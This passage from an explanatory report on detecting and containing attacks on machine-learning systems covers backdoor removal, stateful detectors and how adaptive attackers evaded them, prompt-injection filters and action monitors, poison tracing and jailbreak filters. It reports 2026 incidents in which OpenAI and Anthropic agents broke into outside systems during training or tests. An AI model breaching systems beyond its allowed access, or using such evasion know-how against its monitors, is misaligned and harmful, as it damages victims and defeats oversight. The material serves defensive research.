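This is compatible with Esfandiari and colleagues' guarantee, which applies when the attacker changes the data and the defender can examine them. Here the attacker does the training and delivers only the model. Scanners can still help, since many attackers will plant something cruder, but a clean scan can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe.

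### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose a defense that doesn't depend on detecting tampering. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The method grew out of work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of sums, scattered at random. To add x and y, choose a random number u and calculate

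P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three calls to P are correct. The chance of that is 0.85³, or 61 per cent, which is lower than if P is called directly. But P always returns the same answer for a particular sum, right or wrong. With a new u each time, the errors vary, so a majority vote can remove them without identifying which sums P gets wrong. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of the results are wrong is about 1 per cent.

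The same method works on a model if the true answers follow a suitable rule. Suppose the correct risk score for a payment is its amount divided by 10, and a backdoor gives a payment of exactly $913 a score of 1 instead of 91.3. The bank can instead ask the model to score two payments that differ by $913, such as $1,500 and $587. Their scores are 150 and 58.7, and the difference is the correct score, 91.3. The bank can also cope with occasional errors by repeating this with other random pairs and combining the results.

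The method is safe because it relies on the model's answers to random inputs instead of its answer to the suspicious one. Each random input looks ordinary, and the model must answer most of them correctly or it would fail normal accuracy tests. Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a vote among noisy copies of an input, lacks this protection because the copies are all close to the original. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs in that region without noticeably reducing its accuracy.

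Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for true labels that are close to a weighted sum of the features, a polynomial, or a rule from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. They are accurate on average, though not always correct, and the attacker no longer controls them. The proofs rely on assumptions about the true labels, but they assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender can't check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can work for every kind of data.

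So removal can succeed where detection is impossible, and a defender who acts only after finding a backdoor may give up a usable defence. But for now few real systems meet the conditions for removal, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. Card fraud, for example, doesn't follow a simple weighted sum, since $900 may be normal at a jeweller's and suspicious at a petrol station. If it did, the bank could easily train a simple scorer on its own records and wouldn't need to clean one trained by someone else.

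Developers have also hoped that further training on clean data would remove any kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, two more rounds of clean training left the file-path attack on the largest model almost unchanged, at 92.0 per cent before and 92.7 per cent after. If the bank has reason to distrust a merchant model, it would do better to discard the model and train a replacement from scratch on data it has checked.

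## Can attacks be detected while the system is running?

Checks before release can't find an attack that begins with the first query to the finished system. An attacker who can't inspect a model has to try many inputs and watch the answers, and these attempts can form a pattern even when each one looks harmless. Stateful detection looks for these patterns, so Tramèr's theorem about judging single inputs doesn't limit it. The figures for the bank and the mail assistant are again illustrative.

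### Remembering earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for an online service that labels images and reveals nothing but the label. Someone who wants the service to call a particular dog a truck, after changes too small to notice, must send many slightly different versions of the picture, because each label reveals very little about what to change next. Honest users rarely send 50 near-copies of anything. The detector uses this difference as follows:

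1. A neural network turns each new image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training gives similar lists to pictures that look alike, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar lists in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query. The service then closes the account and clears its history.
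4. Otherwise, the detector adds the new list to the history and the service answers the query.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. They then ran two existing attacks, unmodified, on small colour photographs. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 6,377 detections in 325,200 queries and the other 288 in 14,720, or one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught the attacks about as early as it could.

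Adaptive attackers did better by disguising each query so that it looked different to the detector but would probably keep its label. The best of these attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time and triggered 97 detections per success, or one for every 138 queries. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught the same attack only 12 times, so the neural network improved detection.

To estimate the work factor, Chen and colleagues considered an attacker with only one account who wants to avoid every detection. If the service remembers queries for 100 hours, the attacker must wait for the history to expire 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it remembers the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can push out the suspicious ones by sending 10,000 harmless ones each time. At the prices Google then charged for labelling images, this would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without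 a detector.

The detector can't detect an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and sends it once. It also doesn't help against an attacker who will accept any error. That attacker can just send ordinary pictures, because the classifier in these tests was right 92 per cent of the time and so got about one in 13 wrong.

### One history for all accounts

Closing accounts deters only attackers who can't easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers can have as many accounts as they want. In its tests, the earlier detector flagged less than 2 per cent of an attacker's queries, and attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time. The percentage flagged is low because the detector clears its history after each detection, so it can flag at most about one query in 51. That rate is enough to deter attackers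 if they lose a valuable account each time they are flagged.

Blacklight keeps one query history for all users and rejects suspicious queries without closing any accounts. It first rounds the colour values in an image coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then cuts the image into overlapping strips of 20 values (3,053 strips for a small photograph) and hashes each strip with a secret number so that attackers can't predict the result. Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint and flags the image if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query. Changing one colour value alters at most 20 strips, so near-copies usually share most of their fingerprint.

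Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image tasks. Blacklight detected four of the attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the fifth after 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images. An attacker could wait after each rejection until the history is cleared, but with a daily reset even the fastest attack would take about three years.

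### The 2023 re-test

These results didn't hold up against attackers who adapted to the detectors. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four stateful detectors, including the two above, against such attackers. For every combination of dataset and detector in its main comparison, at least one attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time or more.

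Newer attackers needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts to beat the detector that closes accounts, far fewer than the 97 that Chen and colleagues had estimated. In most of the attacks, the detector still closed each account after about 50 queries, but the attacks now needed only 67 to 1,063 queries in total. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the newer attackers could see the model's confidence or accepted any wrong label. But it shows that a work factor measured in accounts can fall sharply when someone invents a more efficient attack.

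Making Blacklight stricter with a higher threshold raised false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, but every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. On the small photographs, one attack needed about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues estimated that the added queries would cost $1 to $18 on commercial services.

They blame the information these detectors give away, since an attacker can learn something from each rejection about which queries the detector treats as similar. Chen and colleagues had suggested closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm. The bank can't hide its reaction as easily, because a thief knows at once when a payment fails.

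*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of a general class of these detectors. It describes a basic trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms, which designers had mostly handled by choosing settings that worked well in tests.

### Looking for a trend in the answers

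Similar queries can have innocent causes, such as a security camera sending repeated pictures of the same street. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second test. The detector collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, then checks whether the model's confidence in its first answer follows a trend over the group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to shift steadily during an attack. With the camera's pictures, it should go up and down without a pattern.

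On larger photographs, this detector caught essentially all the attack queries. Blacklight caught 91 per cent with its normal settings, but 42 per cent of what it flagged was harmless, mostly camera pictures. When Lee and colleagues adjusted Blacklight to avoid these false alarms, it caught only 54 per cent.

The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 6 per cent for the new detector, here meaning the share of flagged queries that were harmless. The test had 1,000 attack queries and 7,000 harmless ones, and about 64 of the harmless ones raised an alarm. The false alarm rate in the usual sense, the share of harmless queries that were flagged, was therefore 0.9 per cent. In a service with few attackers, a much larger share of alarms would be false.

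Lee and colleagues also report that the detector withstands the 2023 attacks, but the evidence comes from their own tests. Blacklight's designers had also tested their detector against adaptive attacks. Waiting for 15 similar queries can also let an attack succeed by chance before it is detected. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one attack that relied on random changes fooled the model for larger photographs in a quarter of cases, after an average of two queries.

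Nearly all this research is about images, where honest queries seldom resemble each other, but honest card payments often do. Thousands of people buy a $4 coffee at the same chain at eight in the morning, so a fingerprint made of merchant, amount and hour would match constantly. The bank would need a measure of similarity that detects a thief's search, such as a series of slightly different amounts tried on one card.

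### Repeated tries and lockout

Even an imperfect detector greatly reduces an attacker's chances if being caught once ends the attack. Suppose a thief makes 500 tries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success. With no detector, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 99.3 per cent, by the formula used earlier for repeated emails.

Now suppose the bank catches each try with a probability of 10 per cent before it can succeed, and locks the thief out when it does. A try can then end in three ways. The bank catches it (10 per cent), it gets past the detector and succeeds (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 per cent), or it gets past the detector and fails (89.1 per cent). After a failure the thief simply tries again, so what matters is how often success comes before a catch:

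chance of success before lockout = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 8.3 per cent

A detector that catches only one attempt in ten cuts the thief's chance of success from near certainty to about 8 per cent. If it caught half of all attempts, the chance would be 1 per cent.

The calculation assumes that a lockout is final. A thief with ten accounts that the bank can't connect has ten separate chances:

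1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ = 58 per cent

On average, the thief would need 12 accounts for one success, which would cost about $240 at $20 per stolen card. If the bank could tell that the ten accounts belonged to one person, perhaps because they all used the same phone, it would close them all when it caught the first, and the thief's chance of success would fall back to 8.3 per cent. Improving the bank's ability to link accounts could therefore be worth more than improving the detector.

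Assuming that tries are independent also makes the bank look safer than it is, because a thief can learn from failures. And a detector that always gives the same answer to the same input will miss every repeat of a payment it has missed once.

Lockout also makes the risk from false alarms add up, because every honest payment is another chance to be locked out by mistake. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest payments, a customer who makes 500 payments a year has a 39 per cent chance of losing the card that year. The bank could accept that rate if a flag only triggered a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment, but hardly if it closed the account.

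### Copying a model with ordinary questions

Model extraction is harder to detect than a search for one evasive input, because someone copying a model wants answers about many different inputs and doesn't need to send nearly identical queries. An early detector called PRADA measured the distances between a user's queries and raised an alarm if those distances didn't follow the bell curve expected of honest use. Chen and colleagues argue that disguising the queries would defeat PRADA because it compares images pixel by pixel, and that an attacker could also add meaningless queries until the distances did follow a bell curve.

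*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) showed that a type of defence borrowed from digital watermarking can also hinder the copying of decision trees, which are simple models that classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. In digital watermarking, an owner hides a pattern in a picture or recording to prove where it came from. An attacker who can repeatedly query a program that checks pictures for the watermark can gradually work out the pattern, much as someone copying a model works out its decision rule. The borrowed defence keeps a history of these queries.

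Borderline queries can expose attackers who copy a model efficiently, since they ask about the cases where an answer reveals most about the model's rule. Lee and colleagues describe a detector, designed to counter evasion, that flags accounts with many queries for which the model's two most likely labels are almost tied. The bank could count how often a card's payments score close to the approve-or-hold threshold. If 1 per cent of honest payments score that close, independently of each other, the chance that at least five of an honest customer's last ten payments do is about 1 in 40 million. But these assumptions don't hold for real customers. Someone who often buys jewellery abroad may score near the threshold every time, so the bank would have to compare each card with its own past payments.

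A patient gang can copy the model using only ordinary payments, without testing borderline cases. If its payments have the same mix of amounts, shops and hours as honest ones, and it spreads them over unconnected cards, no test of their content can tell the two apart, so the defender can only look for unusual volume.

Detection can still make copying expensive. Suppose a gang could build its copy from 1,000 borderline payments but would need 100,000 ordinary ones, and each stolen card costs $20 and allows ten payments. If monitoring for borderline payments forces the gang to use ordinary ones, the cards cost $200,000 instead of $2,000. A company that sells access to a language model has less evidence to work with, because a customer who asks millions of varied questions may be copying the model or may just run a large business.

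### Reading the text for hidden instructions

A prompt injection can succeed with a single email, so the mail assistant can't always wait for a pattern across several. Many proposed detectors search incoming text for instructions that don't belong there. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 11 describe filters of this kind. Some use a large language model to check whether the text contains an injection, which can catch subtle cases but adds the cost and delay of another model call. Others use smaller, faster models.

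The known weakness of these detectors is that the attacker writes the text they judge, so an attacker who can test different wordings can search for one that gets through. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to create the injected text, while researchers still tested defences mainly against handwritten examples. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise call defences brittle if they rely on the model to recognise malicious instructions.

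Three of the defence papers monitor the model's internal activity instead. For example, they measure how much attention the model gives to each part of its input, and raise an alarm if the attention moves from the user's request to a passage in an outside document. This gives an investigator some evidence of where the injection is. But the attacker's text still produces the activity being measured, and similar detectors, which used a network's inner layers to identify altered images, failed against attackers who took the detectors into account.

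The system also has to act on a filter's alarm. Only 6 of the 41 defences work at the level of a word or short passage, while 17 judge a whole message or everything the model has been given. If the assistant refuses an entire email thread because of one suspicious sentence, anyone who can reply to the thread can stop the user from getting a summary of it. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 41 defences protects an agent's availability, or its ability to keep working under attack.

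### Checking what the agent does

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by checking the actions an assistant proposes. If the user asks for a summary of today's mail and the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor can easily detect the mismatch without reading the mail. The attacker has to find a harmful action that fits the request, which is harder than finding wording that looks innocent.

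It is hard to decide whether an action fits what the user wanted. Of the 41 defences, 15 rely on a language model to make that connection, and 9 rely on a person. The model may be wrong, and the person takes time. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest supporting uncertain judgements with information from outside the model. They cite SkillFence, which corrects a voice assistant's misunderstandings by checking the user's browsing history and installed apps. The mail assistant could check whether its user has paid an account before, using a payment record that a stranger's email can't change.

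The monitor also has to observe actions in a form that shows what they do. Some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a click's position on the screen doesn't reveal its effect. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where it can recognize an order for a bank transfer whatever the agent clicked.

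A sequence of actions can be suspicious even when each action looks normal. The assistant might ordinarily search the mailbox for invoices or write to a new address, but doing one right after the other is suspicious when the user asked only for a meeting time. Some of the defences that Wang and colleagues review therefore analyse the record of an agent's whole run, or track where its data go.

The maker can also combine evidence from different users. Suppose a stranger sends the same injected email to the assistant's 10,000 users, one after another. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching it first. These chances are independent for each copy because the model reacts differently in every mailbox. If the maker blocks the email for everyone after the first catch, the attacker has an 8.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, the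 same as a thief with one account. This works only if the maker can recognise the email when it arrives again. An attacker who rewords every copy is like a thief with 10,000 accounts, and blocking the sender won't help much because new email addresses are nearly free.

### Random audits

An attacker who knows what a detector looks for can try to avoid it, but can't predict which cases a random audit will check. Suppose the bank picks 1,000 of its million daily payments at random and phones the cardholders to ask whether they made them. The answers are trusted labels, meaning labels from a source the attacker doesn't control, and they arrive within a day instead of two weeks.

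The fraud ring from the earlier analysis makes 100 stolen-card payments a day. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit, so the bank finds at least one on

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent

of days. Within two weeks the chance is 75 per cent. On average, the ring gets through 1,000 payments before an audit finds one, which at $400 each comes to $400,000.

That average is the same however fast the ring works. At 1,000 payments a day, the ring would take $5.6 million in the two weeks before victims' reports typically arrive, but an audit would find one of the payments after about a day. Audits are therefore most useful against fast attacks, and they also help where victims don't notice the loss at all.

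The bank can find the ring sooner by phoning one randomly chosen customer of every small shop whose approvals have suddenly risen. If the ring's shop takes 100 stolen-card payments a day and 40 from the ring's own accounts, the bank has a 71 per cent chance of reaching a victim on the first day. Otherwise, it reaches a member of the ring, who will say that everything is fine. The auditors who make these calls should be separate from the staff who take fraud reports, since a bribed employee who did both jobs could hide the fraud from both checks.

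Audits measure what the other detectors miss, since a missed attack raises no alarm. If the bank audits 3,000 randomly chosen approved payments and finds no fraud, it can be 95 per cent confident that fraud makes up less than 0.1 per cent of approved payments. It could also call a random sample of customers whose payments it held to find out how often it refuses honest people.

These audits are less useful for testing a new scorer. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a week of audits would contain about seven frauds, too few to tell which of two scorers is better. The bank would have to audit more of the payments that either scorer rates as risky, and adjust its calculations for the extra sampling.

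### Strong attacks are easier to see

Attackers who want to stay hidden usually have to settle for a weaker attack. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) studied this tradeoff for poisoned training records in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. A pipeline that retrains every night has to check for such records continually. They repeated an earlier attack on a method that selects the most useful features for a model. The attack moves a poisoned record step by step in whatever direction increases the model's error most. The record ended up at the edge of the region the attacker had allowed, far from any real data, where a very simple outlier test could remove it.

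They then gave the attacker a second aim:

W′ = W − φ · Λ

W is the damage a record does, Λ measures how much it stands out, and φ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. At φ = 0, the attacker maximises damage and is easy to catch. As φ rises, the attacker places the record closer to the real data, where it is harder to detect but does less damage. In one version, Λ is infinite for any record further than a set distance from its nearest neighbour, so the attacker never exceeds that distance.

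This trade-off makes a detector useful even if it never raises an alarm, because an attacker who wants to avoid it has to accept a weaker attack. Similarly, the adaptive attackers who got past Blacklight often needed extra queries to do so.

But the argument by Frederickson and colleagues is about how much a record lowers a model's overall performance, and backdoors don't have to lower it at all. Many records with weak effects can also add up, as the fraud ring's small payments do.

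Suppose the bank flags any small shop whose daily approvals rise by more than 50. To avoid being flagged, the ring would have to stop at 50 stolen-card payments a day, which would halve its takings over two weeks from $560,000 to $280,000. But it could open a second shop for $500 and run 50 payments a day through each. The rule limits the ring only if the bank can recognise that both shops have the same owner.

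## What has to follow once an attack is detected?

In the bank's poisoning example, the fraud ring puts through 100 stolen-card payments of $400 a day. Suppose an auditor finds one of them on the second day, but the alarm sits in a queue until victims' reports arrive on the fourteenth. The ring still takes $560,000, as much as if the bank had no auditors. The loss depends on when somebody stops the payments:

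loss = daily takings × (days until detection + days until containment)

Each day of delay costs the bank an illustrative $40,000, whether the delay comes before or after the alarm. A better detector is therefore wasted money if nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to hold payments.

### Six steps at the bank

If someone does read the alarm, the bank's response has six steps:

1. Contain the attack. The bank holds all payments to the ring's shop, blocks the stolen cards and the ring's accounts, and pauses the nightly retraining.
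2. Preserve records. It copies the recent scorers, the payments and labels behind each one, the merchant model and the log of decisions.
3. Find the cause, which could be poisoned records, a tampered merchant model, the exception in the approve-or-hold rule or plain evasion.
4. Return to a scorer and a data set from before the attack.
5. Repair the system by removing the bad records, closing the way in and retraining.
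6. Check that the repair holds.

Containment is much the same as for ordinary software, because the bank can hold a shop's payments without waiting for a new model.

Preserving records takes more thought because labels change. When a victim reports a payment, the bank changes the payment's label from "harmless" to "fraud". If the bank overwrites the old label, nobody can later reconstruct the data the scorer learned from on a given night.

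Going back to an earlier version is also harder than with ordinary software, because yesterday's scorer has the same blind spot as today's. If the ring spent a month on small payments and then two weeks on theft, the last scorer from before the attack is about six weeks old and wasn't trained on the frauds that have appeared since. If the bank restores that scorer without cleaning the data, the next night's training will reintroduce the blind spot.

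Checking the repair is perhaps the hardest step, because a model's fault can't be traced to a single line, as a bug in ordinary code usually can. The bank can run the ring's 1,400 stolen-card payments through the new scorer, and vary their amounts and hours to see whether similar payments get through. Good results wouldn't rule out a second poisoned pattern that nobody has used yet.

### Tracing an error back to its training data

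It is hard to find the cause when the cause is data, because each training record may have contributed a little to any answer the model gives. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, describe a method that starts from a single error the attacker has caused. It needs the input, the wrong answer, the model and the complete training data, and works by clearing innocent records until only the guilty ones remain:

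1. For each training record, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that record.
2. Sort the records into two groups according to these changes.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one group, then give it the attacker's input again. Do the same for the other group.
4. If forgetting a group leaves the model at least as confident in the wrong answer, clear that group.
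5. Split the remaining records again, and stop when no further group can be cleared.

In symbols, the method clears a group if

J(θ⁻, x, y′) ≤ J(θ, x, y′)

where x is the attacker's input, y′ the wrong answer, θ the original parameters and θ⁻ the parameters after forgetting. A small J means that the model is confident in y′. In a test with a patch as the trigger, J was 0.09 for the original model. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned one, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

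Shan and colleagues tested their method against six kinds of poisoning on images and malware files. In every setting, at least 98.4 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned (the precision), and it flagged at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned records (the recall). In a set of 50,000 small photographs, about 5,000 of them poisoned, it would flag roughly 4,945 of the poisoned ones and about 25 clean ones. Wrongly flagged records matter here because the result may lead to an accusation. A search took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one machine.

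After one successful attack, an investigator has information that a scanner lacks before release. When the trigger was a pair of glasses worn in a photograph, tracing found 97 per cent of the poisoned records, while a backdoor scanner adapted to the same task found none.

Attackers who knew the method could weaken it only by also weakening their own attack. In one test they made the poison resemble clean data, which cut the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent but left precision at 95.9 per cent. The paper reports that no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by more than 4 points. However, its results include a larger drop, from 99.8 to a still good 94.1 per cent, when attackers added harmless records to fill the gap between poisoned and clean ones.

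The bank is unlikely to do as well. The backdoor tests on images used training sets that were 10 per cent poison, while the ring's 1,200 payments are 0.004 per cent of a month's records. The experiments also began with errors known to come from poisoning, whereas most frauds the bank misses are missed because of ordinary mistakes or evasion. The method traces only the records behind the error it starts from, so a second ring's poison would stay in the data.

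Later work has extended tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace an error to the participants who caused it. They found that defences applied during training often gave little protection when participants' data differed greatly or many participants were malicious.

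### Removing the influence of bad records

The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that by the time anyone identifies poisoned data, it may already have affected the model. The obvious repair is to delete the bad records and train again from scratch. This is practical for the bank's scorer, which trains overnight, but for a large language model it means repeating the most expensive part of development. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining from scratch by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records.

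Researchers developed unlearning mainly for privacy, where the model's owner knows exactly which records to remove. The owner of a poisoned model often knows only some of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) stress in *Potion* that retraining from scratch fails in this case, because the remaining poison puts the trigger back. Suppose the bank finds 30 of the ring's 40 accounts. The other ten supplied 300 payments a month, and the new scorer would learn from all of them. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a language model. A fraud scorer may react differently, but the bank can't dismiss 300 payments a month as too few to matter.

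Schoepf and Foster's method tries to remove the whole trigger using only the known part of the poison. It lowered the model's accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average, compared with 5.68 per cent for SSD, the earlier method it builds on.

Another approach uses influence functions to estimate how much each record contributed to an answer. Shan and colleagues found that the method's precision and recall were below 69 per cent on small photographs. On a larger collection, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) nevertheless uses influence functions to unlearn poison, and likewise notes that unlearning is difficult when the owner doesn't know all the manipulated data.

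Even an owner who knows exactly which records are poisoned can't always reliably remove their effects from the model. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods, assuming the owner had already identified the poisoned records. How well the methods worked still varied significantly with the type of attack and its setting. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of images with false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

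Attackers can also target the removal process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data designed to slow down some unlearning methods, then ask for its deletion. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal this attack because it targets computing time. A bank that can retrain from scratch overnight has little reason to accept the risks of unlearning.

### When the model has leaked

A thief may copy a model's parameters from the server instead of tampering with them. The thief can then search for evasive inputs on their own computer, without sending the bank any test purchases. Replacing the model doesn't solve the problem, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. In tests reported in *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022), an average of 86.6 per cent of attacks designed for a leaked image classifier also worked on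 its replacement.

Their system, Neo, pairs each replacement with a filter. Neo trains every version on the same pictures plus a different set of unrelated, computer-generated ones. The versions therefore agree on ordinary pictures but differ elsewhere. An attacker who has only the leaked version will produce inputs that fit it suspiciously well, so the filter calculates

gap = J(new model, x, y) − J(leaked model, x, y)

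where y is the new model's answer. The gap is close to zero for ordinary pictures. For one attack on small photographs it averaged 1.62. If several versions have leaked, the filter uses the largest gap.

After one leak, the filter caught at least 98.9 per cent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It gets weaker with each further leak, because an attacker can design inputs that fool all the stolen versions at once. Shan and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20 per cent of attacks got through. By that standard, Neo recovered from an average of 7 to 11 leaks at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, but only about four with no false alarms. Methods adapted from earlier research recovered from fewer than two. Most adaptive attacks made little difference, though one in which the attacker built imitation versions reduced the average number of successful recoveries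 from 7.1 to 5.4.

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but each input has to pass through every leaked version as well as the new one, so answering took seven times as long after seven leaks. The false alarms would be a bigger problem for the bank, because a 5 per cent rate would hold up 50,000 of its million daily payments. Neo also depends on someone noticing the theft, since an owner who doesn't know a model was copied has no reason to replace it.

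### Retraining a filter from one example

Some repairs leave the main model unchanged. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful material it was trained to refuse. They accepted that some jailbreaks would succeed, and measured how well a developer could block other jailbreaks after seeing a few.

Peng and colleagues used six types of jailbreak and three language models, each behind a filter that reads incoming prompts. For each type, another language model tried up to 1,000 times to imitate one successful example for other harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on the imitations together with harmless prompts.

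The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same types of attack by a factor of more than 240, and of variants it hadn't seen, such as the same request in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the filter was retrained on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.3 per cent when it was also trained on the full set of imitations.

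After catching one injected email, the mail assistant's maker could also train a filter on 1,000 rewordings of it, which might help the filter recognise the next one. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't include prompt injection. The unseen variants were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the filter learns may find ways around it. Other filters did badly against adaptive attackers, so the maker should expect to repeat this process often.

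Quick retraining also relies on two conditions that Peng and colleagues set out: the developer must find new attacks soon after they begin, and no single successful attack can do great harm. An attacker who needs a long series of answers gives the developer time to react. But a forwarded private email can't be recalled, so retraining the filter afterwards doesn't help the victim.

### How long discovery took in 2026

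Three incidents made public in 2026 show how much the time to discovery can vary. In each case an AI developer's own agents, not an outside attacker, got into other people's systems during training, testing or internal use, so the developer's safeguards had failed as well as the victim's.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents later tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, give the dates of what followed:

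| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |

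OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could do so only because it had kept records of them, which is a good reason to preserve records before anyone knows what to look for. But OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its internal record, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

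The agency confirmed the weakness within five days of being told, so faster confirmation would have made little difference. The delay was long because the agency failed to notice the breach in June and OpenAI was slow to find and report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

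Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. The earliest tests took place at least three months before the disclosure.

The victim noticed much faster when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had a slight advantage in this comparison, since a three-day attack leaves more to notice than a single visit to a statistics portal. Three cases also can't establish a typical delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered.

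### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes responding to attacks a legal duty for some AI systems. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to cause errors and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no time limit for detecting an attack or responding to one.

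These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

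Article 15 probably would not apply to the example bank's scorer, because the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank also used the scorer to decide who gets a credit card, the exemption would not cover that use.

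## When is detection a better choice than prevention?

Every alarm, including a false one, costs money to answer. The bank should choose detection if the losses detection avoids, minus the cost of answering alarms, exceed what a preventive defence would save. That depends largely on how rare attacks are. All figures for the bank and the mail assistant are again illustrative.

### Why most alarms are false

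Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000,000 daily payments are attacks, and a detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless payments, the bank gets 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The detector classifies 99 per cent of all payments correctly, yet fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

Most people guess a much higher share because they ignore the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this mistake means for computer security. By Bayes' theorem,

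share of alarms that are real = b·D / (b·D + (1 − b)·F)

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. At the bank b is only 0.0001, so F matters far more than D. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would raise the share of real alarms from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alarms, and 47 per cent of all alarms would be real.

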